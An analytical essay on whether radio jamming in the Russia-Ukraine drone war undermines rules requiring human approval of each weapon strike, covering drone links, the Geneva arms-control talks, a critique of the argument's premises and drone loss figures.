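# Jamming and the case against requiring a human in the loop for weapons

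## Remote control, jamming and the kinds of human control

A human in the loop is a person whose approval a weapon needs before it attacks. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over how far the law should require one. The war between Russia and Ukraine has made the argument more practical. Both armies rely on small armed drones that a pilot steers by radio, and both jam the connection by transmitting radio noise. Once the connection breaks, no approval can reach the drone. Some people conclude that a rule requiring a human to approve each strike is unworkable against an enemy who jams.

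### How a small attack drone flies

The dispute centers on the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, whose pilot wears goggles showing live video from its camera. Russian and Ukrainian forces began using FPVs on the battlefield in late 2022, and the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, says they were indispensable to both armies by 2023. A pilot can crash the drone and its explosive charge into a target, drop munitions from it, or use it to scout.

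Two radio links normally join pilot and drone. The control link carries the pilot's stick movements to a receiver on the aircraft, and in some systems it also sends back battery voltage and signal strength. The video link carries the picture to the pilot's goggles. Military Machine's *The Anatomy of an FPV Attack Drone*, a popular guide, names ExpressLRS, an open-source radio protocol that works at around 868 or 915 MHz, as one of the two dominant control protocols. Distance, obstacles or jamming can cut the control link, and the pilot then loses control of the drone. Losing only the video is nearly as bad, because the drone still responds but the pilot cannot see where it is going.

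Satellite navigation is separate from remote control. A receiver for GPS or a similar system works out its position from the timing of signals that several satellites broadcast. MP-IDSA, a defense institute in New Delhi, lists such receivers among the aids that ordinary drones use when flying with some autonomy, along with motion sensors, laser scanners and cameras. An FPV pilot can do without satellite navigation and steer by landmarks in the video, while a long-range drone on a preset route depends on it much more.

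The pilot rarely works alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes pilots operating close to the front with a headset and a tablet, guided by live data from separate reconnaissance drones and by a navigator who helps map the terrain and track the target. In a description of a crew by RSI Europe, a drone company, the navigator is the most experienced member and commands the team. He turns target data from an operations center into directions such as "behind the building". An explosives engineer fits the charge, which is often the most dangerous job when the team works from a fixed position, because he has to leave cover. Some teams add people to handle the signal relay.

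By the same company's account, the pilot may never see the target directly and relies on the navigator. The person who decides to strike may therefore be the navigator or an officer in the operations center, rather than the pilot, and may be watching video from a different drone over a different link. Jamming the attack drone stops that person's decision from reaching the aircraft but does not necessarily cut off their video.

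### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming means transmitting noise or other signals strong enough at the receiver to drown out the signal it needs. If a drone on a preset route loses satellite navigation, it drifts off course unless it has another way to fix its position. If it loses its control link, it falls back on its lost-link behavior, which its makers or crew set in advance. It may return, loiter, land, destroy itself or carry on.

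Spoofing means feeding a system false signals that it processes as real. Commonly, a fake satellite navigation signal makes the receiver calculate a position that may be kilometers off, and the autopilot then steers to the wrong place.

Jamming leaves a gap in the data that software can usually detect, so a designer can provide a fallback. During successful spoofing, plausible data keeps arriving, so there is no gap to detect. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the philosophers Lundgren and Wood describe both as attacks on the capacity to navigate or communicate, and they point out that many such attacks cover an area rather than target a particular aircraft. A jamming crew can therefore defeat a drone it never noticed.

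Jamming and deception have opposite implications for human control. Jamming cuts the link between the operator and the weapon. A weapon that needs no operator after launch has no link to lose, which makes it attractive in a jammed area. But its sensors and navigation can still be deceived, and there is no operator watching to notice the mistake.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms classify weapons by the operator's role, not the machine's sophistication. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the Pentagon's three categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, which the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while an operator monitors it and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once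 activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention.

The first category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after an operator aims them at a chosen target. The operator may have no control after launch, but the Pentagon still counts a human in the loop because a person picked the target. The category has never required a link that works until the explosion.

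On-the-loop supervision, by contrast, needs a link throughout. If jamming cuts the link and the weapon keeps attacking, the supervisor can no longer call off its attacks and is now out of the loop. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers this to some degree, since it expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them.

Under that definition, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Engaging a target means attacking it, and selecting one means picking it out from the possible objects, which the machine does by comparing sensor data with criteria that people loaded beforehand. Lundgren and Wood insist that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a moral or legal sense, so "selects" is best read without implying such a decision. They call this definition the standard view because armed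 forces, the Red Cross and critics of these weapons all hold some form of it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), for instance, describes systems that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor processing, without human input.

The definition depends on what a weapon does, so it covers old devices as well as new ones. Lundgren and Wood note that landmines meet it, as do missiles that home in on radar emissions. It also excludes much that looks futuristic. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the human operator of a remotely operated drone may make every decision about targets and force.

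Diplomats in Geneva have discussed the same verbs for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the treaty's expert group agreed on a working characterization of lethal autonomous weapons that added "identify" to "select" and "engage". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated two understandings for the record, which appear in an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript.

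The first point was that a weapon's capability counts, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. A drone that a pilot normally flies, but that can switch to choosing its own targets after losing its link, would then seem to qualify as autonomous even if its crew rarely uses that mode. The second point concerned groups of targets. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, such as "those four tanks by the bridge", they have chosen the targets. If they specify a class of object, such as "any tank in this valley", and leave the system to determine which members of the class to attack, the system selects the targets.

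### One attack under three arrangements

Suppose a crew has orders to destroy an armored vehicle somewhere behind a village. American planners divide such an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This section uses five simpler steps: find the vehicle, identify it as an enemy vehicle, decide to attack it, approach it, and strike it.

Under remote control, people do all five. A reconnaissance crew spots the vehicle on video, someone identifies it, the navigator or an officer decides, and the pilot flies the drone in by hand. The link has to hold until impact. If jamming breaks the link 300 meters from the target, the attack most likely fails, even though the decision to attack was made minutes earlier.

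Terminal lock-on changes only the end of the attack. The crew still finds, identifies and chooses the target, and the pilot flies the drone close enough for its camera to pick up the vehicle. The pilot then marks the vehicle on the screen, and onboard guidance steers the drone to it. Jamming after this point does not protect the vehicle, but it prevents the pilot from breaking off the attack if, for example, a civilian car pulls up alongside.

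With onboard target selection, people decide before launch on a search area, a description of the target and how close a match the software must find. The drone then flies to the area, searches it and attacks whatever fits. One weapon of this general type, the Israeli Harpy, has existed for years. It hunts air-defense radars and can search an area where nobody knows the location of any radar. It circles, compares the emissions it picks up with a stored library of hostile signatures, and dives on a match, or aborts if the radar switches off.

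| Step | Remote control | Terminal lock-on | Onboard target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person | Person | Machine, in an area that people set |
| Identify | Person | Person | Machine, against a profile that people built |
| Choose | Person | Person | Machine |
| Approach | Person | Person, then machine | Machine |
| Strike | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Link needed until | Impact | Lock-on | Launch |

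The machine guides the strike in both of the right-hand columns. The columns differ in the row marked "choose", and lawyers make roughly the same distinction. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, uses the Harpy as one of his examples in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). He argues that identification and selection are never wholly automatic, because people always fix the criteria, build the target profile and set the confidence level. People can settle in advance that a rocket launcher is a lawful target, but they cannot confirm in advance that the particular object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not an ice-cream van.

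Lundgren and Wood also think that having a machine track a target that a person has already identified is much less fraught than having the machine find the target and pass it to a person for tracking. So the amount of automation in a weapon is a poor guide to how much a person has decided. For example, a drone could fly itself across 50 kilometers of jammed territory and still attack only the bridge that an officer picked on a map.

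### Live approval, human judgment and "meaningful human control"

Three ideas tend to get mixed up in arguments about jamming, and only one of them depends on a radio link by definition.

Live approval is a person's decision on a particular strike, made during the mission over a working link. The phrase is a plain description, not an official term. Its meaning is the least open to dispute, since somebody either approved the strike over the link or did not. But the definition does not require careful judgment, so a person who has two seconds and a blurred picture meets it as fully as one who has studied the target for an hour.

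The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service stresses that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control. People can make most of these decisions before launch.

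In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), Firlej and Taeihagh call the 2012 directive arguably the first official reference to "human control". This is a little odd, since by their own account American officials avoid the word "control" because it too strongly suggests constant human input. They also quote a remark by the US delegation in Geneva that an operator who only presses a button by reflex, to approve whatever strikes the weapon recommends, has plenty of control but exercises hardly any judgment.

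An officer can also exercise a good deal of judgment without approving any single strike, for example by studying a stretch of front, confirming that civilians have left, picking a weapon that responds only to tanks and limiting it to 20 minutes. The US government has described the word "appropriate" as flexible, with no fixed level of judgment that suits every context. That flexibility is a weakness, because it is hard to name a case that would clearly fall short.

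The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from campaigners, and most accounts credit the British disarmament group Article 36 with introducing it in 2013. It remains the standard demand of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the Geneva talks in March, the coalition argued that responsibility and accountability depend on such control, and named the user's functional understanding of the system as a key component. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly treats testing and predictable performance as essential to making human control meaningful, and it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

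People can understand a weapon, test it and limit its targets before launch, without a communications link. Neither document equates meaningful control with live approval of every strike, though both groups want far tighter limits than the Pentagon accepts.

The Geneva negotiators never settled what "meaningful human control" requires. Their December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the Americans' "judgement" with the campaigners' "control". By September 2026, the UNODA (2026) program of events around the talks included a discussion of "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Sari reports that delegations repeatedly objected to the combined wording as vague, but he would rather leave it open than see the group rush to adopt a bad definition.

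Even governments that dislike new rules can accept the word "control". Russia's delegate at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* called human control an important element of compliance with the law of war, and added that it is up to each state to decide its forms and methods.

The timing of human control matters most for the jamming argument. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a civil society bulletin on the talks, In den Bosch asked delegations in 2025 whether, for some systems or situations, people could exercise judgment and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. On the last day of the September 2026 session, Türkiye said it read the text as not requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and as allowing autonomous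 functions within mission parameters that a human has authorized beforehand.

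## The argument from jamming, premise by premise

Journalists were making the argument from jamming years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Atherton (2018), in *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, described remotely piloted aircraft as an "anomaly of open skies". American drone strikes had depended on skies without enemy aircraft and a radio spectrum without interference. Against an opponent with fighters and jammers, Atherton expected the machines to operate with only minimal human control.

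Few writers set the argument out in full. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. A capable opponent will often cut the link between an armed drone and its operator.
2. No practical means keeps the link open.
3. A weapon that completes its attack without a link does better than one that needs a link, and the added risk is acceptable.
4. People can exercise judgment over an attack only through live approval, so a rule that protects human judgment must demand a live link.

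The conclusion is that the rule should go.

### What the premises claim

The argument depends heavily on the word "often" in the first premise. If jamming stops one attack in ten, a crew with cheap drones can launch another. If it stops nine in ten, an army that insists on live approval gives up most of its drone attacks.

The second premise depends in the same way on "practical". Nobody can jam a drone that trails a fiber-optic cable, so the premise has to mean that cables, relays and better radios are too short, too expensive or too quickly countered. Clayton Swope, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, defends roughly this version in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*. He expects no "silver bullet" against jamming, because each side keeps defeating the other's latest equipment and what works one week may be obsolete the next. He concludes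 that human control can never be assured, even from one mission to the next. But a link that nobody can guarantee may still work most of the time, and Swope predicts only that jamming will sometimes succeed.

The third premise combines a comparison with a value judgment. A drone that finishes its attack after link loss wastes less than one that crashes. The harder comparison is between a drone that finishes an attack on a target a person chose and a drone that picks its own, and people who write about "autonomy" in general often skip it. Opinions on acceptable risk also differ among people who want these weapons to exist. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of his company's models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he granted that autonomous weapons may prove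 critical to national defense, but called today's most advanced AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to power them. An expert interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, said that a drone flying 200 kilometers on its own could develop a fault on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

The fourth premise is about what judgment is and when a person can exercise it, rather than about radio, so counting lost drones could not confirm or refute it.

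### Why the argument needs the fourth premise

If the first three premises are true, an army that insists on live approval will lose many attacks that it could otherwise have completed. That is a reason to stop requiring live approval, but a government could still require human judgment by having an officer assess the area, the type of target and the time limit before launch. To conclude that no rule protecting human judgment can survive, a proponent has to add that only live approval counts as human judgment.

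"Unworkable" also overstates the problem. A crew can always obey a live-approval rule under jamming by setting the drone to abandon its attack when the link fails. The rule therefore means giving up some attacks, and whether that loss is acceptable is a moral and political question. States have accepted military disadvantages before, for example when they banned blinding lasers without first showing that the lasers were useless.

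The best reason to think the rule gives up too much is that an enemy could exploit it. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, raises this objection to his own proposal. If a weapon loses permissions whenever its information gets worse, the enemy will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. He replies that leaving the weapon with full authority during jamming does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would rather have designers decide before the mission what a cut-off weapon may still do. It might be allowed to navigate, keep tracking a target, relay data, and attack certain kinds of target that several independent onboard sensors can confirm. Jamming would then give the enemy some protection, but not a complete sanctuary.

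Defenders of strict rules can also use the fourth premise. If judgment is indispensable and requires live approval, a drone whose link is jammed must not attack.

Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, comes close to defending the premise, at least for close combat on the ground. He led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, and he argues that soldiers must read intent and context on the scene. A child crouched by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and an officer who writes target criteria the day before cannot know which. But his own story also gives a reason to doubt the premise. In 2009 he had radio intercepts, sniper reports and working communications when he authorized his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, so even for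 him the need for a person in the lethal decision depends on the setting.

### Carey's diagnosis: link, time and attention

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues against live approval more bluntly than most. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, August 2026), he calls the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead, a casualty of the war in Ukraine".

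He thinks live approval depends on a communications link, time to decide, and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war has undermined all three. Jamming routinely cuts the link, and the operator's role then often ends at lock-on, hundreds of meters from impact. Where links survive, operators report more engagements than they can meaningfully review. Ukraine also plans to have fewer operators supervise more aircraft.

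Carey claims that live approval of each attack cannot be the primary safeguard, because modern electronic warfare eliminates the conditions it requires. He grants that live approval is sometimes possible, since fiber-optic drones can have a link nobody can jam and calmer settings still allow deliberate approval.

That goes too far, because jamming disrupts only the link. It does not shorten the time an operator has or add targets to the screen. Carey also cites estimates of a belt 15 to 25 kilometers deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Those estimates describe how dangerous drones are, and most of these drones still have operators. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an analysis of Ukraine's experience, reports that full autonomy is rare and that in most systems autonomy helps with navigation or terminal guidance. If anything, the deadly belt suggests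 that many links keep working, at least until lock-on.

Shortage of time is a separate problem from jamming, and it can arise when every link works. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a hypothetical case in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he doubted a human operator could tell by eye what they were shooting at. His example involves no jamming. David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, treats the two problems as one in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, where he lists hypersonic missiles, jammed communications and drone swarms as reasons why a person has no time to assess the situation and react. But jamming stops a decision from reaching the weapon no matter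 how long the person had to make it. The operator of a drone circling a parked truck may have twenty minutes to think and still be unable to send a decision if the link fails.

The limits of human attention are a separate problem from jamming. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that searches drone and camera video for targets, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. At that rate, people have to validate more than one result a minute around the clock. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, because operators come under constant pressure to defer to the machine. His objection would apply even to a drone controlled over a cable that couldn't be jammed.

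Jamming and overload also need different remedies. Fiber-optic cables counter jamming but don't help an exhausted analyst. For overload, The Cipher Brief recommends capping the number of priority alerts that any one person receives and treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning sign, neither of which helps a pilot who has lost video to jamming.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers adds another motive. One brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defense minister, wanted operators to control drones from anywhere in the country as a step toward full autonomy. That would take them out of danger but make the army more dependent on its communication links.

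### Moving judgment instead of dropping it

Carey thinks live approval is finished, but he still wants to hold commanders responsible for decisions they can make at human speed, chiefly choosing a weapon's program and marking on a map where and when it may attack. This amounts to rejecting the fourth premise.

Most other proponents reject it as well. Omand imagines an AI system that trades military effect against civilian harm according to weights that commanders assign in advance, and he would hold the commander who set the weights accountable for the result. T. X. Hammes, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes even a landmine as a "human starts the loop" weapon in the council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, since people designed its trigger and decided where to lay it. *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges in Fielding Lethal Autonomous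 Weapons*, a commentary from the Federalist Society, an American legal organization, suggests that launching a drone with preset limits on area and time may satisfy the Pentagon's requirement for human judgment, even if nobody intervenes during the mission.

These writers differ widely on how much human judgment to keep. Hammes defines human involvement so broadly that a minefield qualifies, while Carey wants decisions recorded so that an investigator could check them afterward. But they agree that people can exercise that judgment before launch, and none argues for eliminating it.

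Swope comes closest to the full conclusion. He wants machines that decide for themselves "what to destroy and who to kill in ambiguous battlefield conditions". But his model is Bullfrog, an American counter-drone system with one mode that allows a human in the loop and another that is fully autonomous, so crews can use full autonomy only where conditions call for it.

### The appeal to military effectiveness

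Swope's main concern is winning. He writes that soldiers cut off from their commanders can survive and win, but remotely operated machines that are cut off "do not work". Hammes calls full autonomy the "logical conclusion" of the contest between drones and jammers, because an autonomous drone has no vulnerable radio link and needs no GPS guidance. Hammes also finds it hard to imagine a more unethical decision than going to war and sacrificing citizens without giving them the weapons to win.

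The Congressional Research Service reports a belief that autonomous weapons would let forces operate where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems may not work. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on these weapons, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that they are increasingly critical as the US military prepares for potential combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

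Armies can stop short of the "logical conclusion," since terminal lock-on and cameras that recognize landmarks both get around jamming without letting the machine choose a target. Hammes observes that many munitions whose operators still select the target are only a software upgrade away from autonomy. The remaining step is therefore small, but it doesn't follow that jamming forces armies to take it.

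He also argues that autonomy is the only practical way to fly thousands of drones at once. He may be right, but this argument is about the supply of pilots and would hold even without jamming.

### Rivals who will not hold back

Al Carns, the British armed forces minister, makes the argument from rivals' conduct in the 2026 *Financial Times* article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. He says there must be a human in the loop, but that it must be possible to take the human out when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Carey calls this a contradiction. A more charitable reading is that Carns wants a weapon with two modes, but then the human in the loop is a default and not a requirement.

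Other officials reason in the same way. *Autonomous weapons systems*, Westminster Brief's record of questions in Parliament, quotes the British government's warning in its Strategic Defence Review that competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". The Congressional Research Service reports that senior Pentagon officials have said the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Omand asks whether European countries can in good conscience deny their forces this technology while expecting them to face enemies who have it.

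The evidence about rivals is thinner than these confident statements suggest. Omand asserts that Russia and China have already fielded weapons that kill without a human in the loop, but he names none. Swope's Russian example is a tank-like robot that "could conceivably one day" operate autonomously. The Financial Times reports suspicions that Russia uses Lancet drones to strike autonomously, but says the level of human involvement is unclear. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the only evidence that fully autonomous weapons have killed soldiers is a Ukrainian engineer's account of a Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut. Outsiders know very little, so the thin evidence doesn't show that Russia or China is holding back. Anews also says that little is known about autonomous features in military systems generally.

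Even if the rivals ignore every limit, they gain a military advantage only if weapons that choose their own targets fight better, which is the third premise. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, disputes this and warns that opponents will exploit reliance on autonomy by deceiving the machines. An enemy's conduct also does not cancel the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Carns did not suggest otherwise, and said that Britain would stick to its strict rules on autonomous weapons.

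The appeal to rivals depends on jamming in only one respect, which Swope points out. He thinks Russia and China will probably jam as much of the spectrum as possible once they have autonomous weapons, because they will no longer need it for the tactical fight. An army that flies its drones by radio has to worry about jamming them itself. If Swope is right, the spread of autonomous weapons would make lost links more common.

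The same reasoning appears in arguments against a treaty. Omand sees no realistic chance of a treaty banning these weapons, given the Russian and Chinese programs. Hammes says that a medieval papal ban on crossbows and the naval limits agreed after the First World War only briefly slowed effective weapons. The Federalist Society commentary adds that Russia officially supports human control but has consistently refused to agree to international guidelines. These are reasons to doubt that a mutual rule would last. But the complaint that restraint is one-sided applies to a country that limits itself alone, and it is much weaker against a rule that also binds the country's rivals.

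### Fewer stray and wasted weapons

Some proponents argue that autonomy could protect people whom a jammed weapon might hit by mistake. A drone that has lost its link may come down in a field or on a house, whereas onboard guidance could take it to the target its crew intended. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, made the broader claim that automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement can let weapons strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Hammes similarly argues that smart mines are less likely than older mines to hurt bystanders because they are designed to distinguish combatants from noncombatants.

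An old mine explodes under anyone, so almost any sensor improves on it, but a drone that picks its own target should be compared with a drone whose pilot can see the target. To avoid wasting a jammed drone, designers only need to ensure that it reaches the target a person has already chosen, so the appeal to waste supports terminal lock-on fairly well but gives little support to onboard target selection.

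An accident in Latvia shows how hard it can be to tell the two risks apart. On May 7, 2026, two Ukrainian drones struck a Latvian oil facility. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times about another theory, which the Latvian military had discussed. It holds that the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming had disrupted them. Better onboard guidance might have prevented the accident if interference alone pushed the drones off course, but onboard guidance helped cause it if the second theory is correct.

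### Who actually asks for live approval

American proponents of the argument are partly attacking a rule that does not exist. Horowitz points out that the Pentagon's directive intentionally omits the words "human in the loop". It does require "appropriate" judgment, which he takes to mean an informed human decision before the use of force. His example is a future missile fired at enemy aircraft where communications have failed. After launch it searches for a target with image-recognition software, and nobody can call it back. A commander authorized the use of force and an operator launched the missile, so in his view people have exercised their judgment.

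He still thinks the myth does damage, because officials hesitate over a restriction that doesn't exist and senior leaders sometimes repeat the myth in public. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since the US government committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using them.

Horowitz's reply answers complaints about American policy, but other governments do require a human in the loop. Ukraine's defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media. The same article states that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with that rule. Practice also seems mixed. In Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, Fedorov describes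 technology that automates 95 percent of an interception, though an operator still selects the target and orders the strike. The Cipher Brief describes another Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each one.

Britain's written policy is looser than its minister's phrase about a human in the loop. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That wording does not specify that a human must approve every strike.

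The campaigns mostly ask for something other than a human in the loop. Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, with restrictions on the rest. After a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a similar ban that would also cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that go further and want a preemptive ban on all lethal autonomous weapons. Under the American definition, even that ban would permit a drone to finish its attack after losing its link if an operator had already selected the target.

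The larger numbers from Geneva measure support for negotiations. The Red Cross cited 163 states behind a United Nations resolution calling for talks on an instrument, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A government can want a binding treaty without wanting a person to approve every strike.

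## How often jamming cuts the link to the operator

The argument from jamming starts with the claim that a capable enemy will often break the link to the operator. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, says the damage comes in the last part of the flight. Jamming works best there for physical reasons. It is harder to establish how often jamming breaks the link, because most published figures give total drone losses without separating them by cause.

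### Why the link is weakest near the target

A drone's control receiver picks up the operator's transmitter and the jammer at the same time, so the link depends on how much stronger one is than the other. In open space, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power. If the operator and the jammer have equal antennas and spread their power over the same bandwidth, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is:

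(Pj/Ps) × (Rs/Rj)²

Pj is the jammer's power and Ps is the operator's. Rs is the distance from the operator to the drone, and Rj is the distance from the jammer to the drone.

Suppose the operator has a 1-watt transmitter 10 km from the drone, and a 10-watt jammer sits beside the target. When the drone is 500 m from the jammer, the operator is 20 times farther away than the jammer. Squaring 20 gives 400, and the jammer's tenfold advantage in power makes the jamming 4,000 times stronger than the signal. At 100 m it is 100,000 times stronger. Even if the operator switched to a 10-watt transmitter, the jamming at 500 m would still be 400 times stronger.

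How much jamming a link can withstand depends on the radio. On a straight flight toward a target 10 km from the operator, the operator's and jammer's signals are equally strong when the drone has covered only 2.4 km. A receiver that can withstand jamming 100 times stronger than its signal would keep the link until the drone was about 2.4 km from the target, and one that can withstand 1,000 times would keep it until about 900 m. Keeping the link to the last 100 m would take a radio that can withstand far stronger jamming still.

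Real jammers often do worse than this. A crew that does not know which channel the drone is using has to cover many at once. If it spreads its 10 watts over a band 50 times wider than the operator's signal, only 0.2 watts falls on the right channel, and the ratio at 500 m drops from 4,000 to 80. A jammer beside the target also has little or no distance advantage against the video link, because the receiver is next to the pilot, about as far from the jammer as from the drone.

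But terrain and low flight weaken the operator's signal more than the formula suggests. When both antennas are close to the ground, reflections can make power fall with roughly the fourth power of distance, and hills and buildings can block the signal entirely, while the jammer usually has a clear line of sight to the drone over its last few hundred meters. The link can also fail with no jammer present. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), by a former Slovak officer who flew FPVs for Ukraine, describes losing the radio connection as his drones descended toward targets up to 10 km away. Sometimes he could not attack at all because the target was behind a hill. Sometimes the pilot climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there, which was much less precise against something as small as a doorway.

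### What the loss figures count

The best-known figure comes from *Meatgrinder*, a May 2023 report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds for the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank in London. It put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month. According to UAS Vision, a drone news site, the figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers whom the researchers interviewed that April and May.

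Watling and Reynolds' figure of 10,000 Ukrainian drones lost each month covers every cause, though people often cite it as a count of jammed drones. They wrote only that Russian interference was "contributing to" the loss rate, in a passage about satellite navigation rather than control links. Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia* attributed all 10,000 losses to Russian electronic warfare and counter-drone weapons, which leaves out crashes and dead batteries.

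The figure of 10,000 a month also can't be turned into a loss rate, because nobody published how many drones Ukraine was flying that spring. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), put Ukrainian production for all of 2023 at around 800,000 drones in *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a public CSIS event. That averages about 67,000 a month, and 10,000 would be 15 percent of it, but output grew quickly during the year and Ukraine also bought Chinese drones. A count of drones that failed to return can also include successful strikes, because an FPV drone destroys itself when it hits its target.

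Later figures measure how many FPVs hit their targets. Robert Brovdi, then commander of the Ukrainian drone regiment Madyar's Birds, gave a range of 20 to 40 percent for both armies in Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*. His regiment counts a hit only if the drone struck its target and someone recorded the impact. He attributed the misses to failed electronics, charges that explode on the way, electronic warfare and small-arms fire. He said that jamming stops "a significant percentage" but gave no number, so the implied failure rate of 60 to 80 percent is only an upper limit on the share of drones lost to jamming.

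Russian estimates are higher. A Russian counter-drone unit told the newspaper Izvestia that 90 percent of Ukrainian FPVs around Bakhmut failed to reach their targets, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit has an obvious interest in reporting a high figure because its job is to stop drones. According to the same account, distance and terrain also contributed to the failures.

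### One crew's record

Jajcay kept the most useful public record. He served for six months in 2024 and 2025 in a hot sector of the Donbas, and he sorted his team's failures by cause. His percentages refer to sorties that the team actually flew:

| Outcome | Share of sorties flown |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the target and the charge exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
| Drone hit the target but the charge did not explode | About 10% |
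| Ukrainian jamming brought the drone down without warning | About 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | At least 3% |
| Everything else, by subtraction | About 10% |

The last row must include dead batteries, drones that lost their signal behind a hill, and pilots flying into trees or power lines, which Jajcay says even experienced pilots did routinely. Enemy jamming was by far the largest single cause, accounting for a little over half of all failures.

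Friendly forces caused a noticeable share of the disruption. Ukrainian units usually warned the team before jamming, which kept its drones on the ground, sometimes for hours. But infantry and vehicle crews with portable jammers often turned them on when they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones, told the CSIS event that both armies lose drones to their own side because units don't tell each other what they are doing.

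The table omits problems that kept drones from flying at all. About a quarter of the team's drones had a fault that prevented takeoff. The most common faults were in the control receiver or the video transmitter, which link the drone to its operator, and they were not caused by the enemy. Wind, rain, snow and fog also grounded drones, as did darkness, since few had night cameras.

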